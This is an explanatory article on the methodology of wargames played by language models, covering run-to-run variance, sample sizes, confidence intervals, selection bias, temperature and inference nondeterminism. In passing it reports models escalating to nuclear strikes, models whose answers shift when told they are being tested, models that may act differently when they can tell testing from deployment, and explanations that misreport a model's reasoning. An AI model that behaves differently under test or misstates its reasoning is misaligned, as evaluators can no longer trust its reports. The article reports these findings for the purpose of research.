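# Language-model wargames: run-to-run variance, sample size and preregistration

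## Wargames played once and wargames that can be rerun

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which players represent the opposing sides, make decisions under a set of rules and face the results. Armed forces, governments and universities use wargames to teach, to think through crises that have never happened and, increasingly, to test hypotheses about how such crises unfold. The players have traditionally been people, but in recent years researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players and recorded the models' decisions when a simulated war is close.

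A wargame with officials or officers is usually played once or a few times. A program can put language models through the same game hundreds of times within hours, whereas human players would manage dozens of games over months, as League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* One complete play of a wargame is a run, and one fixed combination of model, prompt, scenario, rules and settings is a condition. Runs of the same condition do not all end the same way, and run-to-run variance is how much their outcomes differ. Anyone who designs or judges such an experiment has to work out what evidence, beyond a single striking game, would support a claim about the judgment of AI systems.

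### Who plays and who decides the outcome

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, explain how political scientists can run their own wargames or use old ones from the archives. Their definition of a wargame, which Tecott (2022) quotes in *Article Review 157*, requires human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that follow from their choices. This would include games about natural disasters or trade disputes as well as wars, but not computer simulations without people.

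*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a wargame in which the players act as members of the US National Security Council. They must advise the president after an American carrier strike group meets a large number of small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They receive a briefing, a reader on military capabilities and a list of possible responses that runs from diplomacy to invasion. In the first of two moves, they recommend a response and set rules for the use of a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second move, the organizers tell every team that the president has used the weapon, that it misfired, and that there are casualties among the Chinese militia. Each team then plans its next response.

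A wargame also needs an adjudicator to decide the outcome of each move, such as which ships each side loses in a battle. The adjudicator may be a person, a set of rules or a computer model. In traditional games it is a group of staff known as the white cell, which takes in the players' orders and writes the situation for the next round. Tecott, who taught at the US Naval War College when she wrote her review, describes adjudicators who work under time pressure, explain little, and sometimes push the game where they want it to go. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) add in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that a white cell could steer the game toward a result its sponsor needs to justify a program.

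### Why most human games happen once

The most obvious burden is preparation. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that designers have to write the scenario, adjudication logic, intelligence assessments and player materials before play begins, and that the white cell works hard again in the breaks between rounds.

Qualified players are also scarce. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, a large number for the field, who made up 48 teams. The game had eight versions, which combined two levels of weapon accuracy, two levels of crew training and two kinds of Chinese behavior. Each version therefore had about six teams.

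Players cannot simply replay a wargame, because they remember the first game. A team that has played the Taiwan Strait game once knows that the weapon will misfire, so its second game would measure something else. Designers can reduce this problem by giving up other features. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, gave all players of their nuclear crisis game the same public goals, partly so that one person could play several times. This meant leaving out the secret objectives that make many wargames interesting.

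Even organizers who hold a game every year tend to improve it between sessions. Goldblum and Reddie cite DEGRE, an American series of deterrence games that changed too much from one game to the next for meaningful comparison. Each game in such a series is in effect a separate experiment with one observation.

### Teaching, exploring and testing

Whether a single play is a defect depends on the purpose of the game. Goldblum and Reddie separate three uses.

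A teaching game is meant to change its players. Students have to act on an idea such as deterrence, and an instructor can test them before and after the game. The designers may deliberately steer events. Tecott gives the example of an instructor who weights a battle so that players come away with more respect for the risk of nuclear escalation. The battle's outcome is then part of the lesson and has no value as evidence about wars.

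An exploratory game is meant to produce questions and explanations. The players are often officials or specialists, and the data are their conversations, recorded decisions and discussion afterwards. Such a game can show which information decision-makers ask for, which weapons matter, or which intelligence a player ignores. For Panda and Reddie, much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how and why the players reached their decisions, and one good game may be enough for that.

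An analytic game is meant to answer a specific question, usually about cause and effect. Goldblum and Reddie's example is whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable. An analyst would run several games in which players have these weapons (the treatment) and several otherwise identical games in which they do not (the control), then compare how often players launch a nuclear first strike in each group. This comparison requires more than one game. Goldblum and Reddie think problems arise when an audience treats an exploratory game as an analytic one.

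The same confusion is possible with language models. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, played a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. The states found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after the designers gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they present the result as a hypothesis about the influence of assigned goals and propose a few hundred more runs to test it. This was an exploratory use of language-model wargames, which can also be used for analysis.

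### The move to repeated, randomized human games

Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, traces the wish to make wargaming more scientific to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where two divisions built rival political-military games. One hoped to predict international politics with quantitative methods, while the other regarded it as an art and used games to study intuition and judgment. Lamparth and colleagues, citing Emery, report that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to play that looked more rational and included more use of nuclear weapons.

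Researchers later searched the records of old seminar games for patterns. Letchford and colleagues value that work but note that the archived games almost never share the same scenario and starting conditions, so nobody can run a valid significance test on the differences between them. In *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) argued for generating new games instead. They proposed combining cheap digital game tools with the experimental methods of the social sciences to collect enough human play for replicable statistical analysis. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues gave political scientists a guide to the practical choices, including whether a game should be an experiment at all and how many times to repeat it.

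SIGNAL, a game built by Letchford and colleagues, shows how the proposal works in practice. Three players govern fictional countries called Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. The designers assign players to conditions at random so that cautious or aggressive people do not cluster in one group. Only the types of nuclear weapon available differ between conditions. A fixed rulebook replaces the white cell, which removes one source of bias and allows many games to run at once. The online version logs every move and message. The first campaign, which ended in December 2019, produced 479 usable games, 447 of them online.

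Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analyzed 425 games with 1,275 players. In 209 games the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. The coefficients in their statistical model imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games in each group. The estimated odds of nuclear use were 2 percent higher with the extra weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. A single game could not have produced this finding, because nuclear use was the usual result with or without the extra weapons.

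To run so many games, SIGNAL's designers gave up some realism. They left out battlefield detail and replaced the seminar game's professional policymakers with a convenience sample from a university laboratory's pool and the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Other teams have looked for a compromise, as in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, for which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a cyber-nuclear game with 580 players. Even so, expertise and repetition compete for the same budget in human wargaming. Language models seem to avoid this trade-off, since the thousandth run takes no more effort than the second.

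### The parts of a language-model wargame

Researchers disagree about whether a game without people is a wargame. Under the definition of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, it is not. Panda and Reddie call the idea a category error because they see a wargame as a method for studying human thinking. League and Dawson would replace "human" with "decision-maker" in that description. Both sides agree that games among models yield evidence chiefly about models, which is the most important point for an experiment.

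The model receives its instructions in a prompt, the text it is given before it answers. Like a human player's briefing folder, the prompt describes the role, the crisis, the available forces, the goals, and the form in which to reply. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions and options as their human teams, and added invented personal backgrounds with age and experience drawn from real players' survey answers.

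The harness is an ordinary computer program that sends the model its prompts, keeps the turn order, offers the menu of moves, rolls any dice, updates the state of the game and stores the results. Designing it involves many decisions that don't arise in a game with human players. For example, in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, a single model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then gave the team's choices. When they asked the model for the choices directly, without the discussion, the aggressiveness of its play and the number of actions it chose changed.

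A turn begins when the harness sends the current situation and ends when it has processed the reply. Some designs split the turn into stages. In a set-up described by Panda and Reddie, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the models reflect on the situation, then forecast, then act. Designs also differ in whether one turn affects the next. In the Taiwan Strait game, the misfire happens whatever the team chose in the first move, whereas in a fully interactive game each reply changes the position both sides face afterwards.

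A model can reply by choosing from a menu or by writing a free-form order. Menu choices are easy to record. Lamparth and colleagues had 21 possible actions and recorded each game as a row of 21 zeros and ones. Free-form orders, which League and Dawson used, let a model propose something the designers had not thought of, but an adjudicator then has to interpret the order and decide its effect. That adjudicator may be another language model, whose rulings can also vary from run to run.

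Scoring turns the record of a game into data that an analyst can count. The simplest score is a yes or no, such as whether anybody used a nuclear weapon. An escalation score is a number for how far a move or a whole game raises the conflict. Letchford and colleagues suggest tracking the score over time by classifying each round as, for example, conventional conflict or nuclear attack, and looking at what came before a change in class.

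Finally, the harness needs a rule for ending the game. SIGNAL stops after five rounds and the players know it, so Reddie and Goldblum checked whether players were saving nuclear strikes for the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Some traditional games stop at the first nuclear strike, so their records don't show what the other side would have done next.

### Why the same start can end differently

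A language model generates its answer in small pieces, each roughly a word long. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with identical prompts can therefore diverge at one word, for instance where "blockade" and "negotiate" are both likely. In an interactive game, the harness writes the chosen move into the next prompt, so the two runs continue from different situations.

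A small chance of an event on each turn becomes a much larger chance over a whole game. Suppose, in a hypothetical five-turn game, that a model has a 10 percent chance of ordering a nuclear strike on any turn in which it has not yet done so. The chance of no strike in the whole game is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. About 41 percent of runs will therefore contain a nuclear strike, although the model, the prompt and the rules are the same in every run.

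### Ten games from one start

In an invented example, a harness plays ten runs of one condition and scores each for escalation from 0 (the sides settle) to 10 (all-out nuclear war). The scores, in order of play, are 4, 3, 10, 5, 2, 6, 3, 8, 4 and 5. A report based only on the first run would describe a tense but limited crisis, while one based only on the third would describe an all-out nuclear war.

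The distribution shows which outcomes occurred and how often. Here one game scored 2, two scored 3, two scored 4, two scored 5, and single games scored 6, 8 and 10. Most games scored between 3 and 5, but a few scored higher, and the highest-scoring game reached nuclear war.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games: 50 divided by 10, or 5.0.

The standard deviation quantifies run-to-run variance by measuring how far single games typically lie from the mean. The squared distances of the ten scores from their mean of 5 add up to 54. Dividing by 9 instead of 10, to correct for having estimated the mean from the same scores, gives 6. The standard deviation is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 points.

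Another ten games would probably not average exactly 5.0, and the standard error estimates how much such averages would vary. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games, here 2.45/√10, or about 0.77. Playing more games shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the model's play does not become more consistent. Forty games with the same standard deviation would give a standard error of 0.39.

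A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For ten observations, the usual 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the mean, which here gives a range from about 3.2 to 6.8. The multiplier comes from the t distribution, and the result is only approximate for so few, unevenly spread scores. If many experimenters each played ten runs and computed an interval this way, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true mean, which is the average over an unlimited number of runs of this condition. The interval does not describe where single games fall, and five of the ten scores lie outside it.

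Analysts can also compute such a range with the bootstrap, as Lamparth and colleagues did. A computer draws many new samples from the recorded games and measures how much the result varies.

Many published results are percentages, and these need an interval as well. Suppose a score of 8 or more means somebody used a nuclear weapon. That happened in two of the ten games, or 20 percent. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from about 6 to 51 percent. The ten runs are therefore compatible both with a model that rarely uses nuclear weapons in this scenario and with one that uses them about half the time.

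## Stating the claim before counting runs

The ten invented games above are enough to show that the model can use a nuclear weapon in that scenario. They give only a rough idea of how often it does so, and no information about other models. The number of runs an experiment needs therefore depends on the claim its designer hopes to make, so it helps to write that claim down before the first run.

Every claim is about a population, the full set of cases it covers. An experimenter's runs are a sample from some population, but often a much narrower one than the claim covers. The table below uses an imaginary crisis over a strait to illustrate five kinds of claim and the least evidence that would support each.

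| Kind of claim | Example sentence | Population | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Model A can order a nuclear strike in the strait crisis." | At least one possible run of this condition | One complete record that somebody has checked |
| Rate | "Model A orders a nuclear strike in about 20 percent of runs." | All the runs this condition could produce | Repeated runs of an unchanged condition, all of them counted, with a confidence interval |
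| Comparison | "Model A orders a nuclear strike more often than Model B." | All possible runs of two conditions that differ only in the model | Repeated runs of both models, with an interval for the difference |
| Cause | "An order to win makes Model A launch more often." | All possible runs with the order and without it | Repeated runs of both versions, with everything else the same |
| Generality | "AI models escalate nuclear crises." | All AI models, all simulated crises, or real crises | A varied sample of models and scenarios and, for real crises, evidence from outside the game |

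### What a single game proves

A single game can prove that a behavior is possible. If a model orders a nuclear strike once, it can do so in that set-up, and further runs are needed only to show how often it does.

The record still needs checking, because the harness may have produced the event. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played simulated nuclear crises, and the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one to imitate an accident. Someone reading only the list of moves could mistake such an accident for the model's decision.

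The event being counted also needs a definition. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran an Arctic crisis game in which NATO defense attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI system in the Russian role. The game was meant to assess whether such an adversary could credibly simulate a state's behavior, according to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). One session can show that the system gets through the game and produces moves that fit the role. Credibility is a matter of judgment, so a claim about it needs a standard fixed beforehand, such as a comparison of the attachés' ratings of the AI with their ratings of a human team. A few examples are enough to support a claim that something can happen. For instance, RAND's *AI as Strategist* (2026) concludes from exploratory experiments that even models aware of escalation risks "can be drawn into" spirals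 of move and countermove.

Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a preregistered benchmark built on a new strategy game, an agent called gemini-decision lost all 50 of its games against a reference opponent. The confidence interval for its win rate still runs from 0 to 7.1 percent, so the result is compatible with an agent that wins about one game in fifteen.

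### Stress tests and safety cases

This asymmetry is the reason for stress tests, which put a system under unusually hard conditions to find out whether and how it fails. A wargame can serve as one. The US Army War College's account of an AI examination project describes a proposal by Blair Wilcox and Anthony Pfaff for the Army to use wargaming in officer education as a stress test for generative AI. A single failure in such a test identifies a weakness that developers can investigate, even if nobody knows how common the failure is.

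A failure rate from a stress test, however, is specific to the conditions of that test. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used scenarios that deliberately combined ambiguity, pressure to achieve a goal and the authority to act. The paper warns that its violation rates are higher than those in routine use, where the three rarely coincide. In the study's ordinary chatbot settings, the violation rate was zero. A wargame that corners one side and then counts nuclear launches has the same limitation.

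A safety case has the opposite purpose, which is to make a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A set of wargames without incident is not enough to make that argument. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives one reason. The evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then deploys another, which may act differently if the AI can distinguish the test from deployment. A hundred games without a launch would therefore be only part of the support for a safety case that relied on the model never launching, though a single launch could defeat it.

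### Striking games and the runs behind them

Suppose a model launches a nuclear weapon in 2 percent of its runs. The chance that 100 independent runs include no launch is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one launch is about 87 percent. With 35 runs, the chance is still slightly better than even.

Suppose a model launches nuclear weapons in about 2 of 100 runs, and the experimenter publishes only the most dramatic transcript. The transcript correctly shows that the model can launch, but readers don't see the 98 or so games that ended without nuclear war. They can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model launches in 2 percent of runs or in nearly all of them.

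This can happen without any intention to mislead. If twenty teams each play the game five times, they also produce 100 runs between them. The teams whose games ended quietly have less to write about, so the launch is the result most likely to be published. Even if each published paper honestly reports all five of its team's games, the published record will be unrepresentative.

Selection also distorts comparisons. Suppose eight models each play under four prompts, with twenty runs of each of the 32 combinations, and the true launch rate is 2 percent in every one. The probability that at least one combination shows two or more launches, an apparent rate of at least 10 percent, is about 86 percent. An article about that combination alone would describe an unusually dangerous model and prompt, though its higher rate was due to chance.

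The team can fix this by reporting how many runs it played in all, including those it set aside, and how it chose the game it describes. A transcript picked at random, or the game with the median escalation score, gives a fairer picture of typical play. A team that wants to show the most extreme game can say so and report how many games it was chosen from.

### Rates, comparisons and causes

A claim about a rate is clear only if it defines the event being counted. Payne's study became known for the figure of 95 percent. Panda and Reddie apply it to games with tactical nuclear use, whereas King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives it as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, and describes tactical use as less common. A reader who sees only "95 percent nuclear" cannot tell whether the figure counts threats to use a weapon or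 actual use.

The set-up is also part of the claim, because a rate applies to one combination of model version, prompt, menu of moves and adjudicator. If any of these changes, the old rate becomes a guess about the new condition. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, points out that companies can alter the models behind their online services without notice. He therefore treats the time stamps and the model and provider identifiers as essential parts of his result.

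Showing that one player is better than another takes more evidence than two win rates side by side. In *Legal Is Not Good*, an agent called nimble-decision won 40 percent of its 50 games against the same reference opponent that beat gemini-decision every time. The opponent won 54 percent, and three games had no winner. The benchmark marks this result "n.d." and declares neither side better. A fair coin tossed 47 times, once for each decisive game, would give a split at least as uneven as 27 to 20 about 38 percent of the time. Against another opponent, lookahead, nimble-decision won 64 percent of 50 games, and the benchmark names it the better player, although the interval of 50.1 to 75.9 percent only just excludes an even match.

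Even a well-supported difference between two models does not establish its cause. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) on a wargame study of five models by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one that had not undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer the model's behavior. This does not establish that the training reduces escalation, because only one model lacked it and the models also differed in many other ways, such as their size and the text they had learned from. The observation is a good reason to run an experiment on the same model before and after such training, which would directly test whether the training reduces escalation.

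*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), an experiment on the language of the prompt, is closer to that design. It places nine models in a contest between two fictional nations over a resource called oranium. Each model advises one nation and chooses a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Every model makes a single decision in round 10, after the same history, and only the language of the prompt changes. Earlier choices therefore cannot explain a difference between English and Japanese answers. Random sampling still could, so the design needs repeated answers in each language before an analyst can attribute a difference to the language.

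Chupilkin's experiment provides an example of a strong causal claim. He asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low levels of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times in each of two conditions, for 12,800 judgments in total. The only difference between the conditions was one added sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, mean willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The 95 percent interval for the average drop is 10.7 to 16.2 points.

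Chupilkin notes that his design captures the effect of the whole sentence and cannot separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values". His models gave single ratings and did not play games, so the result concerns only their stated willingness to start a war. A team that wanted to claim the same effect on escalation over many turns would have to run multi-turn games.

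### From a few models to AI in general

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported Payne's study of 21 games among three models. In the headline, those models became "AI" and that simulation became "war games". Panda and Reddie describe two broader readings in the commentary. Some commentators took the study as proof that AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation if armed forces build it into their decision systems. Others concluded that AI could revolutionize wargaming through cheap, automated exploration of strategy. Both groups generalized from the same small sample.

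Additional runs do not remove a model's bias. League and Dawson compare them to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise weight that is still too high. Repeating a human game with new players averages out some of their peculiarities, but a thousand runs of one model share whatever bias that model has. Running one model 48 times is therefore not equivalent to recruiting 48 different expert teams, as Lamparth and colleagues did, because every run observes the same player.

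A claim about AI models in general therefore needs many models, and how the researcher chose them also matters. Chupilkin's 20 models came from 13 developer families, a wide selection for this field, but he describes them as a purposive panel, chosen for breadth, rather than a probability sample. His confidence interval covers only uncertainty within that panel, so it doesn't show how closely a model released next year will follow the pattern. Still, since all 20 models showed the pattern, many current models would plausibly respond similarly.

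The scenarios need the same variety. In the GTBench benchmark (Duan and colleagues, 2024), as summarized in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models played ten kinds of game, including Connect-4, poker and negotiation. They failed at deterministic games with complete information but were competitive in games of chance. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. The dependence on the type of game is the more lasting lesson, since an experimenter who had tried only one type would have reached the wrong general conclusion. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to benchmarks built from a fixed set of classic games, because good scores on them do not allow confident predictions about the messier markets and auctions in which companies deploy models.

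The step from simulated to real crises is the hardest. There have been no nuclear wars between states to check a simulation against, and the setting itself influences how models respond. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in the oranium game, which was presented as academic. Chupilkin's added sentence shifted answers in the other direction. A leader's actual question to an AI adviser might resemble either set-up or neither, so Chupilkin warns against reading his models' low scores as evidence that they are safe for military use.

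### What a few games can offer

Small numbers of games can still be useful despite the demands above, and Panda and Reddie give the best reasons why. Because nobody has observed a nuclear war between states, a game with experienced officials may be the only record of how such people reason about one. The players have to act and face the consequences within the game, which is arguably more realistic than answering a survey. In the debrief, they can explain what they noticed and feared, and why they rejected an option. If planners had assumed that no minister would ever accept a partial defeat, they could learn a great deal from a single game in which a minister did so and explained why. Repeating the game fifty times with students would show only how often students accept a partial defeat.

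This defense concerns human players, and it is weaker when models play. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning for an analyst to interpret, but a model's written reasons may not be the causes of its moves. League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning, and Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers. Panda and Reddie themselves find it difficult to establish why a model behaves as it does. A model's explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. If the explanation for a launch is that a deadline was close, the experimenter can remove the deadline and run the game again. Human players' explanations may also be wrong, but a person cannot replay the same crisis without remembering the first attempt.

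Small samples are also hard to justify on practical grounds, because a team that reports three model games could usually have run three hundred. Cost may still limit very long games with the most expensive models, and three games can be a sensible pilot. They can show that a behavior is possible and suggest questions for the next experiment.

### What games without people are evidence about

In their reply to Panda and Reddie, League and Dawson propose studying machine decision-making with the methods of experimental science. The two pairs disagree over the word "wargame" but agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both treat games among models as evidence about models. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can be used to study "machine psychology", Payne's term for patterns in how models behave, and they call for a more disciplined approach to validating and interpreting wargames that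 involve AI.

They disagree more about how much data on models matters. Panda and Reddie think people still control the decisions in any likely nuclear war, and that a study of models therefore has little to do with the main subject. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI systems to make future decisions, in which case analysts would also have to understand the model's habits. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) share that concern in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They argue for more safety research because military organizations have begun to use language models to explore the consequences of real decisions. The disagreement is about how governments will use AI, so evidence about actual military practice would do more to settle it than further games.

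The other real difference is over why models escalate. Panda and Reddie suspect the training text, which contains a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. They call this explanation plausible and stress how uncertain it is. League and Dawson suspect the goals that designers write into the game. Both could be right, since training text might give a model a tendency to escalate that appears only when the prompt tells it to win. An experiment on goals could show that the instruction matters, but it could not rule out the training text as a cause, because every run would use a model trained on the same material. Testing that would require models trained on different texts, which few outside the AI companies can produce.

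If League and Dawson are right about mixed teams, there is also a population that neither kind of game covers, namely officials advised by AI systems. A game among models shows what the model recommends, and a game among officials shows what people decide without it. Estimating how often officials follow an AI system's advice to escalate requires games in which they receive that advice.

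## Why two runs of the same game differ

The model's random choice of words is the best-known reason runs of one condition differ, but the computers that run the model, the harness, the other players and the company that supplies the model can also cause differences. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation in AI agents by the layer at which each one enters. The table below does the same for a wargame, and its last column gives a test of how much each source contributes on its own.

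| Source | What differs between runs | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The word drawn from the model's probabilities | Repeat one prompt many times at a fixed temperature |
| Numerical differences | The probabilities themselves, by tiny amounts | Repeat one prompt many times at temperature zero |
| Wording and option order | The text that the model reads | Compare several equivalent prompts, each repeated |
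| Dice and error handling in the harness | Chance events, retries and default moves | Replay the same orders with new dice |
| A model as adjudicator | The ruling on the same orders | Submit one set of orders many times |
| The opponent | The moves that the model has to answer | Replace the opponent with a fixed script |
| Vendor updates | The model behind an unchanged name | Repeat a fixed set of prompts on several dates |

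### How temperature changes the draw

Before each draw, the model gives a score z_i to every token i (a word-sized piece of text) in its vocabulary. The software divides each score by a number T, called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. A small T widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token is drawn almost every time, while a large T narrows the gaps and gives low-scoring tokens a higher probability.

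Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are the possible actions of a customer-service program, but they could equally be four moves in a wargame: negotiate, wait, blockade and launch a nuclear strike. Suppose these moves have escalation scores of −2, 0, 10 and 60. The −2 and 60 are the ends of the scale used in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), and the 0 and 10 are invented.

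| Temperature | Negotiate | Wait | Blockade | Nuclear strike | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | −1.3 |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 6.0 |

The model's scores are the same in every row, and negotiating is always the most likely move. The average escalation score still rises with temperature, because a nuclear strike is much further above negotiating on the escalation scale than any other move is below it. If the model faced this choice on each of 14 turns, the chance of at least one strike would be about 1 percent at temperature 0.5, 24 percent at 1.0 and 68 percent at 2.0.

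Temperature therefore changes the average behavior an experiment measures, as well as the spread between runs. The direction of the change depends on the model. If a model gave a nuclear strike the highest score of the four options, raising the temperature would make its average game calmer.

Many services also offer a top-p setting, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a stated total probability, and discards the rest before the draw. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1.0, the software in this example would keep only the first three moves, which add up to 98 percent, so a nuclear strike could not be drawn. At temperature 2.0 the same three moves add up to only 92 percent, so the strike would stay in the draw. Two experiments at "temperature 1.0" can therefore produce different rates of nuclear use if their top-p settings differ.

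The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a sequence of numbers from one starting value, the seed. With the same seed and every other detail unchanged, a run repeats exactly. Repeating a run this way helps find errors in a harness but adds no evidence about the model, since a hundred such runs would all be copies of one game. Hydari and Iqbal also note that a seed controls only the draw. It cannot prevent a timeout or make a commercial service run the model the same way as before.

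### Lower temperatures and calmer games

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured the effect of temperature in a full game. They partly replicated the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which a single language model plays eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation picks from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter used only the neutral starting scenario and ran it with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with openly available weights. They chose this model because it had little safety training and they expected it to escalate readily, making it a hard test for any method of restraint.

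They played ten runs at each temperature. At 1.0 the escalation score per nation averaged 6.37. It fell to 3.96 at 0.5 and to 3.33 at the lowest temperature, which is 0.0 in their design section and 0.01 in their results. The range of scores also narrowed, from about 1 to 12 down to about 1 to 5.

Lowering the temperature to make games more consistent therefore also changes what happens in them. The average of 3.33 describes a model that almost always plays its most likely move, so it is not a more precise estimate of the 6.37 that the model produced at its usual setting. Lower temperature also cut violent escalation by more than 80 percent and posturing, such as military exercises, by more than 40 percent. One would expect this if the model's most likely moves are mild and its violent moves are rare, although Elbaum and Panter didn't test that explanation directly. Their results come from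 one small model, and another might respond less strongly or in the opposite direction.

According to Elbaum and Panter, Rivera and colleagues ran four of their five models at temperature 1.0 and the fifth, Llama 2, at 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the Mistral model's average score by 38 percent, so part of any difference between Llama 2 and the other four models could come from the temperature setting.

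Setting every model to the same temperature doesn't make a comparison fully fair, because vendors use different scales. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their temperature test for that reason. A fair comparison might use each model's default temperature, which is what most users get, and then check whether the models rank the same at other temperatures.

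### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, the formula above would require dividing by zero, so most software instead takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw. In practice, identical requests can still produce different texts, although many researchers have assumed that greedy decoding makes a model's answer repeatable.

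Two runs of the same game differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and a different order can slightly change its final scores for the possible next tokens.

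Researchers have disagreed about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed it to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor, which can combine their partial sums in a different order each time. A Thinking Machines post disputes this, reporting that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. The post attributes the variation to batching, in which a service processes many users' requests together. The software splits up its sums according to the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism. The dispute doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the hardware themselves.

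A tiny change in the scores can change the top token only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a very small model make 32,640 token choices, first with each text alone and then with 32 texts in a batch. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19 percent. Every change occurred where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3 percent of the choices. Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone a second time.

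Such a low rate still affects long texts. If each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of changing, a 400-token reply would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one change, and a 1,000-token reply about 85 percent. After the first change, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the reply may differ too. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had models solve school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. They then lowered this share to 38.1 percent by training the models to separate the top two scores more clearly, with some loss of accuracy.

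Yuan and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. In one example, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". One set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent, so the two answers differed from that word on.

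One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. On a second mathematics test, over 90 percent of the model's answers differed between set-ups. These figures are for BF16, a common number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. With FP32, which keeps 23, only 2.2 percent of the answers differed.

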